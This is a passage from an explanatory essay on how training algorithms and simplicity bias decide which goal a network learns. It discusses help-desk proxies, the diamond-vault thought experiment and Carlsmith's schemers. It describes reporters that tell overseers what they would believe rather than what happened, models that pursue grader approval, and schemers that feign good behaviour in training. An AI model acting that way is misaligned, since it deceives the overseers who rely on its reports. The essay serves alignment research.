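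They then tried both algorithms on training data that two rules fit equally well. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel, whose position also identified the digit. In the test images, the pixel indicated a different digit from the one written. The network trained with gradient descent followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, and the network trained with Muon did the opposite. The data were identical, so the algorithm determined which rule each network used more often.

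Muon does not always favour the spurious feature. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent learned it earlier and relied on it more, and Muon became the better choice. One could have predicted this reversal from speed of learning but not from description length, because a bright pixel takes no more bits to describe than a dim one. A finding about network size from one training algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

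### A stronger preference multiplies an existing lead

Suppose that size does strengthen the preference, and treat the bound on P(f) as if it were an exact formula for how likely training is to produce each goal. For two goals that fit the data equally well,

log₂(odds of the intended goal over the proxy) = a × (K_proxy − K_intended).

A stronger simplicity bias means a larger a. This multiplies the advantage of the goal with the shorter description, but it cannot change which goal that is. The description lengths depend on what the network already represents.

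Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small help desk network with no pretraining needs 40 bits to specify "get the customer to stop writing" and 540 to specify "fix the problem", which is the 500-bit gap used earlier. Now consider two larger networks with richer representations. Network A was trained on a lot of text about people helping one another, so "solve this person's problem" is one of 4,096 concepts it already represents, and picking it out takes 12 bits. People rarely write about silence regardless of its cause, so the network has to build that goal from several concepts, which takes 30 bits. Network B was trained mostly on chat records and product logs. It needs fewer bits than the small network for both goals, but silence still takes fewer bits than fixing the problem.

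| Network | Bits for fixing the problem | Bits for silence | Goal favoured if a = 0.5 | Goal favoured if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 540 | 40 | Silence, 2²⁵⁰ to 1 | Silence, 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1 |
| Large, A | 12 | 30 | Fixing, 512 to 1 | Fixing, 262,144 to 1 |
| Large, B | 20 | 8 | Silence, 64 to 1 | Silence, 4,096 to 1 |

Doubling a makes network A safer and network B worse. Network B still benefits from its richer representation, which shrinks its gap from 500 bits to 12. If silence were the wrong goal in 1 per cent of chats, the crossover formula would put the intended goal ahead after about 150 chats instead of 6,200. If silence never failed in training, the intended goal would stay behind despite the smaller gap.

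The dispatcher experiment of Baines and colleagues looks like a real case of such a reversal. "Choose the cheapest crew" is much shorter than a charter with seven clauses, but training on documents about the charter was enough to make a 12-billion-parameter model usually follow it instead. The networks that came to favour grammatical rules after enough pretraining may be another case. In both, the content of the earlier training changed the order.

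### Existing concepts and patchworks of proxies

The hopeful argument is that large pretrained models resemble network A. They already have the concept of fixing a problem, so fine-tuning only has to connect that concept to the model's choice of actions. On this view, the intended goal adds little complexity beyond that connection.

A single goal can also be simpler than the set of proxies it would replace. The software company might train its assistant on 20 kinds of task, each with its own proxy, such as silence in chats, closed tickets in email and short phone calls. At 15 bits each, these proxies would take 300 bits in total. Even if the goal of solving customers' problems took 60 bits, it would be simpler than the whole set, though more complex than any one proxy. Huh and colleagues make the related point that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

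Whether networks replace a patchwork with one rule depends partly on how they are trained. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with seven input formats and seven output formats that all shared one rule, and trained networks on 14 of the 49 combinations. A network trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and handled combinations it had never seen. One trained with simplified Muon reached an equally low training error, but it learned each combination separately and failed on the new ones.

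Both arguments apply equally well to the goal of winning the grader's approval. A language model has read many reviews, exam reports and performance appraisals, so it also already has the concept of "what the person checking this will approve of". That single concept covers all 20 tasks, because every reward comes from a grader. The argument about patchworks therefore counts against narrow proxies like silence, but not against approval, the most general proxy. Pursuing approval also earns more reward than pursuing the intended goal wherever the grader makes mistakes.

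*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that developers should distrust a simple solution to a problem that has long defeated engineers, because it probably relies on superficial features. In the paper's experiments, a low-capacity network detects shortcuts and determines how much weight each example gets in training the main network. A help-desk company could probably catch the silence proxy this way, because a very small network can detect silence. It would be less likely to catch the approval proxy, which is simple only for a model that already understands people.

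### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined the conflict between truth and approval through a thought experiment in which an AI system controls the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, since it correctly forecasts the false picture.

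The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. Both answer correctly when the diamond is safe and when anyone could see that it was stolen. They differ after a theft that would fool a person, when the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

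If people label only cases they fully understand, the two reporters get identical scores. Adding cases that separate them works only as far as the labellers' understanding reaches. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and supply the true label, and the simulator would answer as a less informed observer and get it wrong. But training could then produce a simulator that checks for every trick a person could have thought of. If the designers gave the labellers AI assistants, a simulator of people with such assistants would still pass. The designers could even have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing recognizable as a diamond, and then nobody could label the examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that the designers also need an inductive bias that favours the translator.

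A preference for simple rules might favour the intended goal at first. A modest predictor may represent the world as objects and places, as people do, so the translation is short. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, which could be long. Christiano and colleagues worry that the translation becomes the longer of the two as the predictor grows. If the predictor comes to represent the world in terms unlike human ones, the translation gets longer, while the simulator still has to imitate the same people. In a language model, which already predicts people well, the simulator may add little complexity from the start.

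The translation may not have to keep growing. Concepts such as "diamond" are useful for prediction, so a larger predictor may keep them alongside its more detailed ones. The agreement about close neighbours that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues weakly supports this, because it suggests that different networks group things in similar ways. The simulator may also grow, because if the labellers get better AI assistants as the predictor improves, it has to imitate people who know more.

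Penalizing computing time instead of length could also favour the translator, since the predictor has already done most of the translator's work, whereas the simulator has to draw its own conclusions from the video. This fails if the translation itself becomes slow. Training could also reward reporters whose answers vary more than the video alone would explain. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the translator.

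### Simplicity does not separate wants from mistakes

A system might instead learn the intended goal by finding the simplest explanation of people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this does not work. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

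When a customer restarts a computer five times in a row, the sensible explanation is that they want a working computer and wrongly think another restart will help. But the customer could also be perfectly rational and want to restart it five times, want nothing and act from fixed habit, or be perfectly irrational and want to avoid restarting it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations like these are always within a small constant of the length of the shortest possible one, because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify which actions were mistakes.

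The theorem leaves two gaps that matter for large models. First, its constant depends on the language in which the explanations are written, and a learner with rich concepts in effect uses a different language from one without them. Second, language models learn from more than people's actions, because people also write about what they want and what they regret. Such writing is still behaviour, so a learner has to assume that "I want it to work" is evidence about what the writer wants. People make that assumption in almost everything they write, and a model could learn it in pretraining. The theorem therefore rules out relying on simplicity alone, but not on simplicity combined with what a model has already learned about people.

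### Double descent and the number of bits at stake

As neural networks grow, their error on new examples first falls, then rises around the size at which they can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explains that the second fall happens because a network that can barely fit the data has few ways to do so, while a bigger one has many and can settle on a simpler one. He therefore expects inductive biases to keep mattering as models grow.

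This supports the claim that inductive bias decides between tied goals, but the bias itself need not get stronger. Mingard and colleagues point out that double descent also occurs in simpler mathematical models related to neural networks. A fixed preference for simplicity will also lead to simpler solutions when more are available. That would reconcile Hubinger's explanation with the finding that P(f) hardly changes once a network can compute almost any function. The second fall in error is also measured on new examples from the training source, where two tied goals lead to the same behaviour, so it is not evidence that the network has learned the intended one.

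Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a particularly worrying case, the schemer, which behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, including goals far simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith accepts that simplicity gives schemers some advantage but expects it to be small. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, it could point to any one of them with 50 bits. Even if each bit took up a whole parameter, the simplest goal would save no more than 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. A schemer also has to work out when to behave well, and training may penalize that extra effort. He also doubts that researchers know enough about training to say how strongly it selects for simplicity in this sense.

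Fifty bits could strongly affect which goal the network learns, even though they are few compared with its size. If training followed the random-parameter formula with a equal to 1, a 50-bit advantage in simplicity would mean odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the simpler goal. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring only if training follows that formula loosely in large models. The best evidence that training follows it closely comes from networks with seven inputs, and a trillion-parameter model trained in several stages could behave quite differently.

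The number of possible goals also matters. Mingard and colleagues found that in their strongly biased network, each extra bit of description length roughly halved a function's probability but doubled the number of functions, so short and long functions had about the same total probability. If goals behave similarly, the very simplest ones need not hold most of the probability, but the intended goal still competes with every other goal that earns as much reward in training. Examples that distinguish between goals can rule out competitors such as silence, but not a schemer that recognizes each example as part of its training and behaves well.
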